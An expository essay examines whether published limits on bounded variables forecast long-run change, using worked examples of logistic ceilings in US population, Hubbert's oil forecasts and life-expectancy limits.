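# Whether Limits on Technological Trends Are Good Guides to Long-Run Change

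## Why limits seem to imply smaller changes ahead

Many of the quantities people use to describe long-run change are bounded variables, meaning that they have a lowest and a highest possible value. The share of adults who can read lies between 0 and 100%, and so does the share of a country's people who live in cities. An engine cannot turn more than all of its heat into work. Over the last few centuries, several bounded variables have moved a long way through their ranges. Some writers have concluded that because so little of the range is left, the changes still to come must be smaller than those that have already happened.

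In *How Big Future Change?*, the economist Robin Hanson makes the argument by listing "big swing" parameters, variables that have moved by more than half of their possible range. The share of people living in cities and the share of nations that are democratic have both risen from low levels to more than half. People once worked nearly as many hours as they could, and now work less than half of their waking hours. Lifespans have risen from near 30 years to near 80, and some say the maximum is 120. Most people can now read, though few once could. Engines and solar cells, once inefficient, now reach half or more of their theoretical maximum efficiency. Hanson also lists slavery, war and the unequal treatment of races and genders. Each of these variables could change by as much again only by moving back toward where it started.

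Suppose that a variable on a range from 0 to 1 has risen from 0.1 to 0.7. It has moved by 0.6 but can rise by only another 0.3, so it can change by 0.6 again only by falling back to 0.1. In general, a variable that started at *a* and now stands at *b* can repeat its rise only if 1 − *b* is at least as large as *b* − *a*, which means that *b* can be at most (1 + *a*)/2. Any rise of more than half the range fails this condition, as do some smaller rises that start high, such as one from 0.6 to 0.85. A smaller change can still be large, however. If 5% of people once lived in cities and 55% do now, the share can still rise by 45 points, compared with 50 in the past.

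Hanson questions the argument that limits on single variables imply less change overall. The argument requires both that the variables with the biggest past swings cover most of what we care about in change and that a full reversal is implausible. If both are true, "future change must be less than past change". Hanson replies that variables chosen because they moved most in the past will generally not be the ones that move most next.

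Both premises leave open whether the limit itself is correct. For city living it can hardly be wrong. For lifespan a great deal hangs on it. The United Nations' Human Development Index, a combined measure of health, schooling and income, places life expectancy between 20 and 85 years, according to Our World in Data's *Human Development Index*. On that range a rise from 30 to 80 has used up 77% of the whole and leaves five years. On a range from 0 to 120 the same rise has used up 42%, which is not even a big swing by Hanson's own definition, and leaves forty. (The figure of 120 is also more naturally a claim about the longest single life, whereas 30 and 80 are averages.)

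This reasoning is much older than Hanson's version. In *The Step to Man*, the biophysicist John Platt (1965) argued that many measures of technical achievement had grown exponentially for years but were already "past the middle of the S-curve". He judged that the acceleration of travel was finished. Steam locomotives had first outrun the fastest animals about a century earlier, commercial jets now flew at 600 miles an hour, and a vehicle that reaches about 17,000 miles an hour is in orbit. He also thought that once people could send sight and sound around the world within two seconds, little remained except to extend the networks. Computers had improved by a factor of roughly 100,000 in twenty years. Their designers saw another factor of 10 or 100 ahead but did not seem to expect another 100,000 in the next twenty years, and Platt noted that the speed of light was a natural limit no longer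 far off. He concluded that his contemporaries might be living through the fastest change in the whole evolution of the human race, "either past or to come".

Platt relied on both physical limits and judgements about the effects of technology. The speed of light restricts what anyone can build. But no law of physics supports his claim that cutting a trip round the world from a day to six hours or one hour could never again make as great a difference. That claim is a judgement about what people would gain from more speed. Platt also saw no end to the growth of scientific knowledge or biological technology, so his conclusion depends on his judgement that the marvels ahead, even in biology, would change society less radically than the previous hundred years had done. Hanson's argument similarly depends on his premise about what the bounded variables cover.

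### Kinds of limit and kinds of outcome

A stated limit is a maximum or minimum that someone published before anyone knew the outcome. Such limits rest on very different grounds.

A definitional limit follows from what is measured. For example, no discovery could raise adult literacy above 100%, although people may lose interest in whether adults can read at all and start measuring how well they read.

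A physical limit depends as much on the stated conditions as on the laws of nature. For example, Platt's limit on computers rests on the fact that no signal can cross a machine faster than light, but a signal has less distance to travel in a smaller machine.

A limit on one design may not apply to another. Particle accelerators, which bring atomic particles to high energies, reached about 500,000 electron volts in the late 1920s. According to Platt, successive inventions then raised the limit to about 20 million electron volts in the 1930s, 500 million by about 1950 and 30 billion by the 1960s.

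An assumed limit is one that a forecaster or statistician sets by convention or judgement, without deriving it. The 85-year maximum for life expectancy in the Human Development Index is a convention of this kind. *World Human Development* (Prados de la Escosura, 2015) recounts that the index used a maximum of 85 years from 1995 to 2009, and that in 2010 its makers replaced this with the highest value yet observed, 83.2. The maximum is now 85 again, but the United Nations Development Programme's *Human Development Index and its components* (2025) gives Hong Kong a life expectancy of 85.5 years in 2023. The statisticians needed the number to put health on a scale from 0 to 1 and were not predicting anything, so Hong Kong's figure refutes no theory of ageing. It does show how easily a number that nobody derived can become the top of a scale, where a reader may take it for a limit. Platt's doubts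 about bigger accelerators also rested on an assumed limit, in this case a guess about what governments would pay.

What happens to a variable for which someone has stated a limit falls under four heads.

| Outcome | What the variable does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Saturation | It slows and settles near the end of its range | Adult literacy in a country where almost everyone already reads |
| Reversal | It moves back towards where it came from | Human development in Central and Eastern Europe, which fell from 0.509 in 1990 to 0.497 in 2000 on the index of Prados de la Escosura |
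| Continued movement | It keeps going in the same direction, past a stated limit or without slowing near it | Hong Kong's life expectancy, now above 85 years |
| Shift to another variable | It stops improving while a different measure advances the purpose it served | The power of a single bomb, once military planners preferred several smaller bombs to one very large one |

If engineers stop wanting more of something, its curve flattens for a reason unrelated to any limit. This is easy to mistake for saturation, and anyone who watches only that curve will report an end to progress. Platt said of larger bombs that "we can if we want to", and that nobody needed them. The engineer John Lienhard (1979), who studied rates of technological improvement, accepted only measures that reflect how technologists have been motivated to change their devices. The speed at which machines carry people meets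 that criterion.

### The choice of scale

How much room a bounded variable has left depends on the scale on which we measure it. On the plain scale a step from 99% to 99.9% is tiny: nine tenths of a point, a tenth of the step from 90% to 99%. An alternative is the log-odds, the logarithm of a share divided by its complement:

log-odds = ln( p / (1 − p) )

The natural log-odds of a share are zero at 50%, fall without limit as the share nears 0%, and rise without limit as it nears 100%. They are 2.20 at 90%, 4.60 at 99% and 6.91 at 99.9%. The step from 90% to 99% is 2.40 and the step from 99% to 99.9% is 2.31, almost the same, because the failure rate falls tenfold each time, from 10% to 1% to 0.1%.

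When the variable rose from 0.1 to 0.7, its odds went from 1:9 to 7:3, an increase by a factor of 21. Another increase by the same factor would bring the odds to 49:1, or a share of 0.98. Measured in odds, the variable can therefore repeat its entire past change without reversing. The claim that only a reversal could match the past change depends on using the plain scale.

The right scale depends on what the share measures. The plain scale is right when every unit counts the same. If literacy rises from 10% to 70%, sixty more people in every hundred can read; a further rise to 98% adds twenty-eight, whatever scale is used. Hanson's argument is strongest for variables like this one. Log-odds are better when the harm comes from failures, or when many successes must follow one another. Suppose a process has a hundred independent steps, all of which must work. If each step works 90% of the time,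 the process almost never finishes (about three times in 100,000). At 99%, it finishes in 37% of attempts. Improving each step to 99.9%, a gain of less than one point on the plain scale, raises that to 90%.

Economists who compare standards of living have argued for decades about how to compare improvements near a limit. Amartya Sen held that raising life expectancy from 75 to 80 is more of an achievement than raising it from 40 to 45. Permanyer (2015), in *Measuring achievement and shortfall improvements in a consistent way*, builds a similar condition into his measures of improvement. He also shows that ranking cases by achievement can give a different order from ranking them by shortfall from the maximum. Suppose one district raises vaccination from 50% to 75% and another raises it from 90% to 99%. The first gains more vaccinated people per hundred, 25 against 9, but the second cuts its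 unvaccinated share to a tenth of what it was, while the first only halves its share.

The choice of scale can decide whether a change counts as a big swing. Following the economist Nanak Kakwani, Prados de la Escosura measures life expectancy and education by the logarithm of the remaining distance to a maximum. This method resembles log-odds but stretches only the upper end of the range. On this measure, world human development rises from 0.076 in 1870 to 0.460 in 2007. With health and education on a plain scale, but income treated and the three combined as before, it rises from 0.173 to 0.702. Only the rise on the plain scale covers more than half of the range.

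Scales that give more weight to gains near a limit need a maximum, and when the maximum is assumed, the results depend on that assumption. If the maximum life expectancy is 85 years, using the logarithm of the shortfall makes Sen's step from 75 to 80 about 5.9 times as large as the step from 40 to 45. With a maximum of 120, it is only 1.8 times as large. Hong Kong, at 85.5, can't be placed on a scale that ends at 85, because its shortfall would be negative and negative numbers have no real logarithm. Prados de la Escosura also quotes a more basic objection from Partha Dasgupta, that equal additions to a long life may have less and less ethical value even as they become harder to achieve. A scale that gives more weight to harder gains therefore doesn't necessarily measure benefit, and someone who forecasts very large change has to say whether the forecast is about difficulty or benefit.

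### The logistic curve

Forecasters who expect a variable to approach a ceiling often use the logistic curve, an S-shaped curve with the formula

y = K / (1 + exp(−r(t − t₀)))

Here *y* is the value of the variable at time *t*, exp is the exponential function, *K* is the ceiling, and *r* sets how fast the curve climbs. At time *t*₀, *y* reaches half of *K*. This is the inflection point, where the slope peaks at *rK*/4 and the curve begins to flatten. Long before *t*₀, *y* grows almost exponentially, doubling about every 0.69/*r* units of time. Long after *t*₀, the gap between *y* and the ceiling shrinks exponentially. The climb from 10% to 90% of the ceiling takes about 4.4/*r* units of time.

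McMaster University's *Growth & Sigmoids* uses the same form for growing populations and turns it into a straight line by taking logarithms. In the symbols above,

ln( y / (K − y) ) = r(t − t₀)

When *K* is 100%, the left side is the log-odds of *y*. A share that follows a logistic curve up to 100% therefore gains log-odds at a constant rate, which makes log-odds the natural scale for judging whether the spread of a habit or device has really slowed. Such a share takes about as long to go from 99% to 99.9% as from 90% to 99%. On a plain chart the line looks flat by then, so the same data can be read as saturation or as steady progress.

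A fitted *K* deserves some suspicion because it is primarily a number that makes a curve pass close to some data, and it takes separate grounds to show that anything in the world holds the variable below it. In a series of fruit-fly counts that McMaster University reproduces, the population grows by about two thirds between readings as it rises from 12 flies to 1,203, and then by only 29% and 16%. The first ten readings look like exponential growth, which is one reason ceilings are hard to estimate from a young curve. T. Royama, of the Canadian Forest Service, objects that the classical logistic was an empirical law without a theoretical basis, and that the usual reading of *K* as the "carrying capacity" of an environment is misleading. *K* can also change. Meyer and Ausubel (1999), in *Carrying Capacity*, extend the equation so that the ceiling itself rises along an S-curve, and fit the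 result to the human populations of several countries.

### What to ask of a stated limit

We can therefore ask of any historical case what limit someone stated, on what grounds, and what happened. One example is the growth of science, from which Platt took part of his argument. In *Little Science, Big Science ... and Beyond*, an enlarged edition of his 1963 book, the historian Derek de Solla Price estimated that science had grown by five orders of magnitude in three centuries. He argued that this growth was logistic and that saturation was inevitable. Platt followed Price on American spending for research and development, and his grounds for expecting a limit were that big research depends on big money and the money was running short.

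In *The Price of Big Science*, Wagner and Kim find that the output of scientific publications still appears to be growing exponentially, contrary to Price's prediction. Among the causes, they mention the networked character of global science and the expansion of publishing venues. A ceiling on what one country will spend on research does not by itself cap the number of papers worldwide, since other countries can join in and new journals can open. Wagner and Kim looked only at publications, so their finding leaves open whether spending in any one country has levelled off.

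## United States population and oil: ceilings estimated from a fitted curve

### Pearl and Reed's ceiling of 197 million

In *On the Rate of Growth of the Population of the United States* (1920), Raymond Pearl and Lowell Reed fitted a logistic curve to the thirteen census counts from 1790 to 1910 and obtained a ceiling of about 197 million people. They did their computations in 1919, before the results of the 1920 census were available, so that census and every later one can be used to test the forecast.

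Pearl and Reed assumed that a population in a limited area grows in proportion to its present size and to the "still unutilized potentialities of population support". *Using Original Sources to Teach the Logistic Equation* (Shulman, 1997) reprints their argument that people in a new and thinly populated country have many children and urge friends abroad to join them, and that both tendencies weaken as the country fills. Under this assumption, the ceiling is the number of people the country can support. But Pearl and Reed calculated their ceiling of 197 million entirely from census counts and the shape they had chosen for the curve, without using any figures for land, food or water.

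In the notation they soon settled on, with *y* in millions and *x* in years since 1780, the curve is

y = 197.27 / (1 + 67.32 exp(−0.0313x))

It passes exactly through the counts for 1790, 1850 and 1910, and three equally spaced points are enough to fix a logistic. Call the three counts y₀, y₁ and y₂. Along a logistic curve the difference between 1/*y* and 1/*K* shrinks by the same factor in every interval of the same length, so the square of the middle difference equals the product of the outer two. Solving for the ceiling gives

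K = y₁ [ y₁(y₀ + y₂) − 2y₀y₂ ] / ( y₁² − y₀y₂ )

With counts of 3.929, 23.192 and 91.972 million, *K* comes to 197.27 million.

The forecast was close at first. Pearl, Reed and Kish (1940) reported in *The Logistic Curve and the Census Count of 1940* that it was 1.6% too high in 1920, 0.25% too low in 1930 and 3.7% too high in 1940. Pearl and Reed had always said that a population would keep to its curve only if no "serious or cataclysmic alteration" of conditions occurred, and they had promised a new curve if one did. They could not tell whether the 1940 error was a temporary fluctuation, but as a token of good faith they fitted a second curve to all sixteen census counts, which gave a lower ceiling of 184 million.

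The table compares both curves with the census counts in Texas A&M's *U.S. Population Data*, in millions of people.

| Year | First curve (ceiling 197) | Second curve (ceiling 184) | Census count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1920 | 107.4 | used in the fit | 105.7 |
| 1930 | 122.4 | used in the fit | 122.8 |
| 1940 | 136.3 | used in the fit | 131.7 |
| 1950 | 148.7 | 143.8 | 151.3 |
| 1960 | 159.2 | 153.0 | 179.3 |
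| 1970 | 167.9 | 160.4 | 203.2 |
| 2000 | 184.7 | 174.3 | 281.4 |

The second curve fit the past better, with a root mean square error of 0.88 million over the sixteen counts, against 1.37 million for the first. But its forecast was worse. By 1950, when Pearl and colleagues had hoped to judge between the two, it was already 7.6 million too low, while the first curve was 2.7 million too low.

The population passed 197 million between 1960 and 1970. The 2020 census counted 331 million people, 68% more than the ceiling. (Pearl and Reed's curve was for the continental United States, but Alaska and Hawaii account for only about two million of the difference.)

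In a 1925 address that Shulman also reprints, the statistician G. Udny Yule explained that the percentage rate of growth on a logistic curve falls continuously from the start, so a population whose rate is steadily rising cannot be following a simple logistic. American growth slowed to 7.2% over the 1930s, then rose to 14.9% over the 1940s and 18.5% over the 1950s. Pearl and Reed had expected births and immigration to weaken as the country filled, but both changed for other reasons. Congress restricted immigration in the 1920s and births fell in the Depression, which flattened the population curve just before the second fit. Births rose in the baby boom after the war, and immigration rose again after Congress abolished the national-origins quotas in 1965.

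Pearl and Reed's condition arguably covers all of this, since they counted economic and social changes among those that could end a curve. But with that condition attached, their forecast is only of where the population would settle if people kept having children and migrating at rates that fit the curve. To use 197 million as a limit on the future, someone would also have had to forecast that people would keep to those rates, and the census counts gave no grounds for that.

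Fitting the curve to more data changes the ceiling again. Texas A&M's logistic curve, fitted to census counts up to 2000, has a ceiling of 442.5 million people. It also puts the 1790 population at 7.8 million, about twice the census count.

### Hubbert's stock of recoverable oil

Oil seems better suited to this kind of forecast, because the amount in the ground is finite. In *Nuclear Energy and the Fossil Fuels* (1956), M. King Hubbert, the chief geological consultant at a Shell research company, pointed out that American crude-oil production had grown by 7.9% a year from 1880 to 1930, doubling every 8.7 years. Ten doublings from the 100 million barrels produced in 1903 would bring annual production to about 100 billion barrels, which no finite resource could sustain for long.

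Annual production from a finite resource must start at zero and eventually return to zero. The area under the annual production curve is the total ever produced, which cannot exceed the original amount of the resource, so the ceiling applies to cumulative production. If cumulative production follows an S-curve, annual production is the slope of that curve and peaks at its inflection point.

Hubbert based his total on geologists' estimates. L. G. Weeks of Standard Oil had put the recoverable crude oil under American land at 110 billion barrels, and Hubbert raised this to 130 billion because recovery practices had improved. He added 20 billion for offshore fields, for a total of 150 billion. Producers had already extracted about 52.5 billion of it. With the remainder, he wrote, it was almost impossible to draw a curve that did not peak at about 1965. When he assumed a total 50 billion barrels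 higher, an increase equal to eight East Texas oil fields, the peak moved only to about 1970. AAPG Explorer's *Hubbert's Curve Piqued Interest* describes the extra 50 billion as arbitrary.

A third more oil delays Hubbert's peak by only five years because production is large and growing. Suppose that production grows by 3% a year from the 2.42 billion barrels of 1955 and peaks when half the oil is gone. Producers then reach half of 150 billion barrels in about 1964 and half of 200 billion in about 1971. An error of tens of billions of barrels in the total therefore changes the date only slightly, so Hubbert's date was more robust than his total.

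American production peaked in 1970, at 9.64 million barrels a day according to the US Energy Information Administration's *Crude Oil Production and Crude Oil Well Productivity, Selected Years, 1954-2011*. Hubbert's first estimate was wrong, since production rose by another 23% between 1965 and 1970, but his second gave the right year fourteen years in advance. He was less accurate about the height of the peak. *M. King Hubbert, “Peak Oil,” and U.S. Energy Policy* gives his forecast as around 3 billion barrels a year, but the actual figure was 3.5 billion.

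Hubbert also did much better than the people who thought his totals too small. Resilience's *Our Petroleum Predicament* quotes a 1962 letter in which Vincent McKelvey of the US Geological Survey called an estimate of 590 billion barrels conservative. Under the same assumptions as before, that total would put the peak in about 2002, but by then production had been falling for most of three decades. According to the Department of Energy's *Crude Oil Production in the U.S*, production recovered to a smaller peak of 8.97 million barrels a day in 1985, then sank to 4.95 million in 2008, about half of the 1970 figure. Hubbert's upper curve of 1956 was right about the broad direction of American production for more than fifty years.

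Production then began to rise. Deming (2023), in *M. King Hubbert and the rise and fall of peak oil theory*, reports that it passed the 1970 peak in 2018. The 4.5 billion barrels produced in 2019 were more than thirteen times the output on Hubbert's 150-billion-barrel curve for that year, and more than six times the output on his higher curve. In 2025 production averaged 13.6 million barrels a day, according to EIA's *The United States produced more crude oil than any other country* (2026). That is a record, 41% above 1970. Yet the number of active rigs in the lower 48 states fell 5% that year, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *US crude output sets new record in 2025, Permian leads growth*.

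The reversal happened because the recoverable stock grew. Drillers learned to bore sideways through a layer of rock and crack it with pressurized fluid, which let them produce oil from shale and other rock that oil barely flows through. By the end of 2021, cumulative American production had reached 239 billion barrels, 39 billion more than Hubbert's higher total.

Hubbert stated that his totals covered only oil that producers could extract with the techniques of the day, which recovered about a third of the oil underground. At that rate, 150 billion recoverable barrels implied some 450 billion in the ground. The amount in the ground is a physical limit, but the 150 billion was a design limit that better techniques could raise. Hubbert correctly expected recovery to improve too slowly over the next 10 or 15 years to affect the date of the peak. He thought improvements were more likely to make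 the later decline gentler, and he did not foresee a second, higher peak.

Hubbert's own paper described such a case. Oil production in Illinois rose after 1905, when prospectors relied on surface geology, and then declined for some 25 years. In 1937 explorers began to use the seismograph, which reveals buried structures, and production climbed to a second peak in 1940, which Deming puts at about four times the height of the first. Hubbert expected a third cycle because nobody had yet explored the deeper rocks. His example of a state with a single long decline was Ohio, where production had peaked in about 1896, but Ohio passed that peak in 2019.

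The paper also shows how quickly estimates of a stock can grow. In his studies of 1948 to 1952, Weeks estimated 155 billion barrels for the Middle East. By 1956 proved reserves there had passed that figure, and Hubbert raised the estimate to 375 billion, which he called a rough order of magnitude. He estimated 1,250 billion barrels for the world, with production peaking in about 2000. World production was still rising well after that. Deming gives 34 billion barrels for 2018, compared with 21.7 billion in 1977.

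Deming, who is hostile to Hubbert and blames his politics for part of the error, argues that the theory was unsound from the start. Hubbert had conceded that a production curve may have several peaks, and in Deming's view this leaves a forecast from a single curve with little or no predictive value. That seems too strong, because a single-peaked curve is a reasonable forecast until a new method of finding or extracting oil arrives on a large scale, which took half a century in the United States. Deming is more convincing when he says that people wrongly took the peak of 1970 as proof of the theory. A production curve of the right shape is weak evidence that a resource is running out. Anthracite production in Pennsylvania rose and fell symmetrically, as in Hubbert's model, but it fell because demand did, and plenty of anthracite remains.

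### What early data reveal about a ceiling

*Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (Tsai, Berleant and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 25 studies that extrapolated technological trends and found that growth curves had remained popular over the past decade. A simple calculation shows why it is so hard to estimate a ceiling from them. Suppose two quantities both start at 1 and follow logistic curves with *r* = 0.1, one with a ceiling of 100 and the other with a ceiling of 1,000.

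| Time | Ceiling of 100 | Ceiling of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.67 | 2.71 |
| 20 | 6.9 | 7.3 |
| 40 | 36 | 52 |
| 60 | 80 | 288 |

One ceiling is ten times the other, but at time 20 the values differ by only 6%. A forecaster who doesn't know the growth rate in advance can't rely even on that difference. If the quantity with the higher ceiling grows at 0.0972 instead of 0.1, the two curves meet at time 20 and are never more than about 1.3% apart before then. By time 60, the quantity with the lower ceiling is at 80 and the other is at about 250.

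Someone who applied the three-point formula in the 1870s, using the US census counts for 1790, 1830 and 1870, would have got very different ceilings depending on the 1870 count. Pearl and colleagues list 38.6 million, which gives a ceiling of 223 million. Texas A&M lists 39.8 million, which gives 354 million, so a 3% difference in one count raises the ceiling by 59%. Raising the 1910 count by the same proportion would have moved Pearl and Reed's ceiling by only about 10%, because by then the growth rate had fallen enough to show in the data. Census errors therefore cannot explain why their ceiling of 197 million was so far off.

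Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021), in *Sigmoids behaving badly*, set out the general problem. They separate the growth of an S-curve from its damping, the process that slows it near the ceiling. In this report's symbols, with the rate of change on the left,

dy/dt = r · H(y) · y

Here *H*(*y*) is the damping function, which is 1 when *y* is close to zero and falls to 0 at the ceiling. In a logistic, *H*(*y*) = 1 − *y*/*K*, so damping increases steadily from the beginning and even early data contain a faint trace of the ceiling. Three perfectly accurate measurements would be enough to calculate the ceiling, but errors in real measurements easily hide the trace. Early data mainly help to estimate the growth rate, while data from after the inflection point mainly help to estimate the ceiling.

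All of this assumes that the curve is logistic, which nothing guarantees. Sandberg and colleagues give the example of a quantity that grows exponentially until it reaches half of its ceiling. If our two quantities grew this way, they would be identical until they reached 50, at about time 39. Even unlimited perfect measurements before then could not distinguish a ceiling of 100 from one of 1,000. A forecaster who fitted a logistic anyway would get a definite number for *K*, but that number would come from the choice of curve. Sandberg and colleagues call this "spurious certainty".

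Early data may not reveal the eventual ceiling when a population contains different groups. If the first people to adopt a device differ from everyone else in what they want from it, a forecaster cannot use their purchases to estimate how many others will eventually buy one. Sandberg and colleagues simulated two epidemics, each in a population with a small group and a large group that differed in immunity and incubation period. The case counts matched for 18 days and then diverged sharply.

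### When a forecaster can recover the ceiling

An estimated ceiling is safest when the data run from well before the inflection point to well after it, but by then much of the change has already happened. Even such data do not guarantee a correct ceiling. Pearl and colleagues' second curve has its inflection point at about 1910, so their data covered 120 years before it and 30 years after it. The curve fitted the data closely, but the population passed the estimated ceiling soon after 1960. They could not have predicted from any amount of past data that births would rise.

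Once a trend has reached its inflection point, a forecaster can also estimate the ceiling if there is good reason to think the curve is symmetrical. In a symmetrical curve, growth slows after the inflection point just as it sped up before it, so the ceiling is twice the value at that point. The logistic is symmetrical by definition. Sandberg and colleagues draw other S-curves that are identical up to the inflection point but then level off at different heights. Yule expressed the same reservation about the logistic in 1925, writing that only experience could show how far the symmetrical form was valid.

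A ceiling is more helpful when it is known from a source other than the fitted curve. A disease cannot infect more people than there are, and the share of households with a telephone cannot exceed 100%. The forecaster then needs to estimate only how fast the variable will approach the ceiling, though the variable may stop short of it. In a simple epidemic model, for example, enough people are immune to stop the spread once a share 1 − 1/R₀ has caught the disease, where R₀ is the number of people each case infects at the start. If R₀ is 3, the share is two thirds. But R₀ is uncertain early in a new epidemic, when the forecast would be most useful.

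Hubbert took his ceiling from outside the production data, which probably explains why his forecast stayed accurate longer than Pearl and Reed's. But an independent estimate is reliable only if the grounds for it are sound. A disease cannot infect more people than exist, but Hubbert's ceiling depended on how much oil drillers could recover, and they invented a way to recover more than he had counted.

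Sandberg and colleagues discuss a rule of thumb from COVID-19 research that predictions become reliable once a variable has passed a third of its ceiling. But applying the rule requires knowing the ceiling. By Pearl and Reed's estimate, the 1910 population was at 47% of its limit, well past a third, yet it was only 28% of the 2020 population.

Knowing how fast the variable grows should also help, though the evidence is mixed. Sandberg and colleagues took five noisy measurements from the early part of a logistic curve whose true ceiling was 1, estimated the ceiling, and repeated the process 500 times. Knowing the growth rate brought the average estimate closer to the true value, from 0.88 to 1.04, but also raised the standard deviation from 0.14 to 0.19, so a forecaster with only one set of data might gain little. The test conditions were also favourable, since the estimates started from the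 assumption that the ceiling lay between 0 and 2, a range centred on the true value.

### The bias towards low ceilings

These errors tend to go in one direction. According to Sandberg and colleagues, early estimates tend to put the ceiling near twice the current value and the inflection point close to the present. In one of their simulated epidemics, the estimated inflection point kept moving later as the forecast date advanced, until the real inflection point arrived. Pearl and Reed's results fit this pattern. Their ceiling was 2.14 times the last count they used, and their inflection point was in 1914, four years after that count.

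The same thing happened during the COVID-19 pandemic. Sandberg and colleagues cite a July 2020 paper that predicted a peak in late October and a worldwide total of 14.12 million infections. When they wrote in 2021, there had already been at least ten times as many cases. New waves of infection and government failures explain some of the error, but Sandberg and colleagues found that forecasts of this kind were consistently too low.

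The simplest remedy they consider is to stop using S-curves fitted to past data as forecasts. They think this is too strict for businesses and governments, which have to act before good evidence arrives. They mainly advise learning as much as possible about the process behind the curve. When the ceiling is unknown, they suggest treating any estimate from before the inflection point as a lower bound, or as an upper bound if there is reason to think that damping sets in strongly at the very start. They also describe a method used by Theodore Modis, who has written on the strengths and weaknesses of S-curves. He fits the curve several times, weighting the data points differently each time, and keeps the highest ceiling.

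Pearl and Reed's ceiling of 197 million was correct if read as a lower bound. A planner in 1920 could have used it to predict that the population would grow by at least another 87%, but not whether growth would stop soon after that or continue until the population was several times 197 million.

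## Life expectancy: maximums passed and gains now slowing

In 1928 the American statistician Louis Dublin used US life tables to calculate what life expectancy would be if every age group reached the lowest death rate he thought possible. His result was 64.75 years for both men and women. US life expectancy was then about 57. Non-Maori women in New Zealand had already passed Dublin's limit, with a life expectancy of 65.93 years in a 1921 life table that he did not have.

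*Broken limits to life expectancy* (Oeppen and Vaupel, 2002) begins its history of surpassed limits with Dublin. By then, life expectancy for women worldwide was about 70. Dublin had calculated "in the light of present knowledge" and had set aside radical innovations, so his figure was a limit on what the medicine of the 1920s could achieve.

### Three measures of the length of life

Dublin's figure is a period life expectancy, which is the average age at which people would die if they faced the death rates of a single calendar year throughout their lives. Real people face the death rates of each year they live through. A girl born in 2025, for example, will turn 80 in 2105 and face that year's death rate for her age.

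Cohort life expectancy is the average age at death of the people born in a given year. It describes real lives, but it can't be fully known until almost all of those people have died, so for living generations it is partly a forecast. Period and cohort life expectancy can move in different directions. A severe epidemic lowers period life expectancy sharply for a year or two, because it is calculated as if the epidemic were permanent, but survivors may still live longer than their parents did.

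Maximum lifespan is the greatest age that anyone can reach. The demographer Wilmoth explains in *In Search of Limits* why a limit on average lifespan need not imply a limit on individual lifespan. If death rates at each age could not fall below some floor, life expectancy would have a ceiling, but there might be no age that was impossible to reach. Life expectancy could also rise a long way without anyone setting a new record. If everyone lived to 110, life expectancy would be 110, but the record would still belong to the person who died at 122.

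### The straight line of record life expectancy

Oeppen and Vaupel tracked the highest period life expectancy for women in any country in each year since 1840. The record rose from a little over 45 years in Sweden in 1840 to almost 85 in Japan in about 2000. The increase was 0.243 years per year, or about three months, and a straight line accounts for 99.2% of the variation. The record for men rose by 0.222 years per year. The ceilings that experts published from 1928 to 1990 lasted five years on average before some country passed them. That average leaves out several more recent ceilings that no country had passed by 2002, so it somewhat overstates how wrong the experts were.

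No single country followed the line. According to the Los Angeles Times' *We Can Live Far Longer, Study Says*, New Zealand held the record until 1950, Norway until the 1980s and Japan after that. A record can keep rising steadily even if each leader slows down, as long as another country overtakes it in time. Oeppen and Vaupel concluded that an apparent levelling off in one country only reflects leaders falling behind and laggards catching up. However, Oeppen told the newspaper that there must be a limit somewhere, "but we're nowhere near it".

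Such a steady rise can follow from a constant percentage fall in death rates. Among adults, death rates climb roughly exponentially with age. Suppose they double every eight years of age, and medicine and better living conditions reduce them by 2% a year at all ages. After about 34 years every rate has halved, so a person of 68 faces the risk that a person of 60 used to face. Deaths then come eight years later on average, so life expectancy has risen by about 0.23 years per year. If death rates fell by only 1% a year, it would rise half as fast. Under these assumptions, life expectancy stops rising only if death rates stop falling. A slower rise means death rates are falling more slowly, which can happen whether or not they are close to a lower limit.

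Before 1950, most of the gain in life expectancy came from lower death rates among the young, and afterwards it came from better survival beyond 65. A 65-year-old Japanese woman could expect to live another 13 years in 1950 and another 22 by about 2000.

Vallin and Meslé (2009), in *The Segmented Trend Line of Highest Life Expectancies*, extended the series to 1750–2005, added better data, and concluded that it is described by several segments with different slopes rather than a single straight line. Part of the disagreement is about which populations belong in the record. Norway's registers for 1840 to 1860 missed some deaths, and the non-Maori New Zealanders who led for decades were a small and highly selected group of immigrants. Their life table was also the evidence against Dublin's ceiling, but women worldwide have since passed it too. If the slope has changed before, a close fit over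 160 years is weaker evidence than it seems that the next few decades will follow the same line.

### Olshansky's case for a limit

S. Jay Olshansky, a public health researcher at the University of Illinois at Chicago, has argued since 1990 that gains in life expectancy must slow. In a paper that year, he and his colleagues called it "highly unlikely" that life expectancy would exceed 85, according to Scientific American's *Human Longevity May Have Reached its Upper Limit*. In the same paper, they set a maximum life expectancy at age 50 of 35 more years, unless researchers learned to control the rate of ageing. Oeppen and Vaupel tested this limit and found that Japanese women had passed it in 1996.

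Women live longer than men, so their life expectancy passes a proposed limit more easily. For both sexes together, the city of Hong Kong has passed 85, but no country in the Japanese health ministry's latest international ranking has. Sing Tao Headline's *日本人平均寿命* (2026) reports that Japanese women lead that ranking with 87.33 years and Swedish men with 82.52. Even a country that combined the two would average only 84.9. Olshansky's limit of 85 has therefore lasted much better than Dublin's 64.75, although Hong Kong has passed it.

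Wilmoth criticizes the method behind the 1990 estimate, a method other demographers had also used. They divided causes of death into those that medicine might eliminate and those that it could not, then calculated how long people would live if the first group were eliminated. The calculation usually assumes that the causes are independent, so that someone saved from a heart attack is as likely to die of cancer as anyone else of the same age. The division is also doubtful. Deaths from infections and accidents become more common with age, as the body weakens, while death rates from diseases that supposedly can't be eliminated vary widely between countries and over time.

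Another estimate of 85 came from James Fries, who in 1980 extrapolated the expected age at death for people of different ages. This rises faster for newborns than for people of 65, and Fries calculated that the trend lines would meet at about 85 years in 2045. Wilmoth objects that nothing explains why the lines should follow separate straight paths until they meet and then stop. According to *Compression of Morbidity 1980–2011*, extrapolations from more recent data put the meeting point at a later date and a higher age, much as new census counts raised the ceiling on the American population.

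Olshansky returned to the question in *Implausibility of radical life extension in humans in the twenty-first century* (2024), which used death rates and period life expectancies from 1990 to 2019 to test whether life expectancy was still rising by about three years per decade, as it had in rich countries for most of the twentieth century. The paper covered Japan, South Korea, Australia, France, Italy, Switzerland, Sweden, Spain, Hong Kong and the United States. Gains had slowed everywhere except South Korea and Hong Kong, which had made much of their progress in the previous 25 years. Most places were gaining less than two years per decade, and life expectancy in the United States had fallen for a time.

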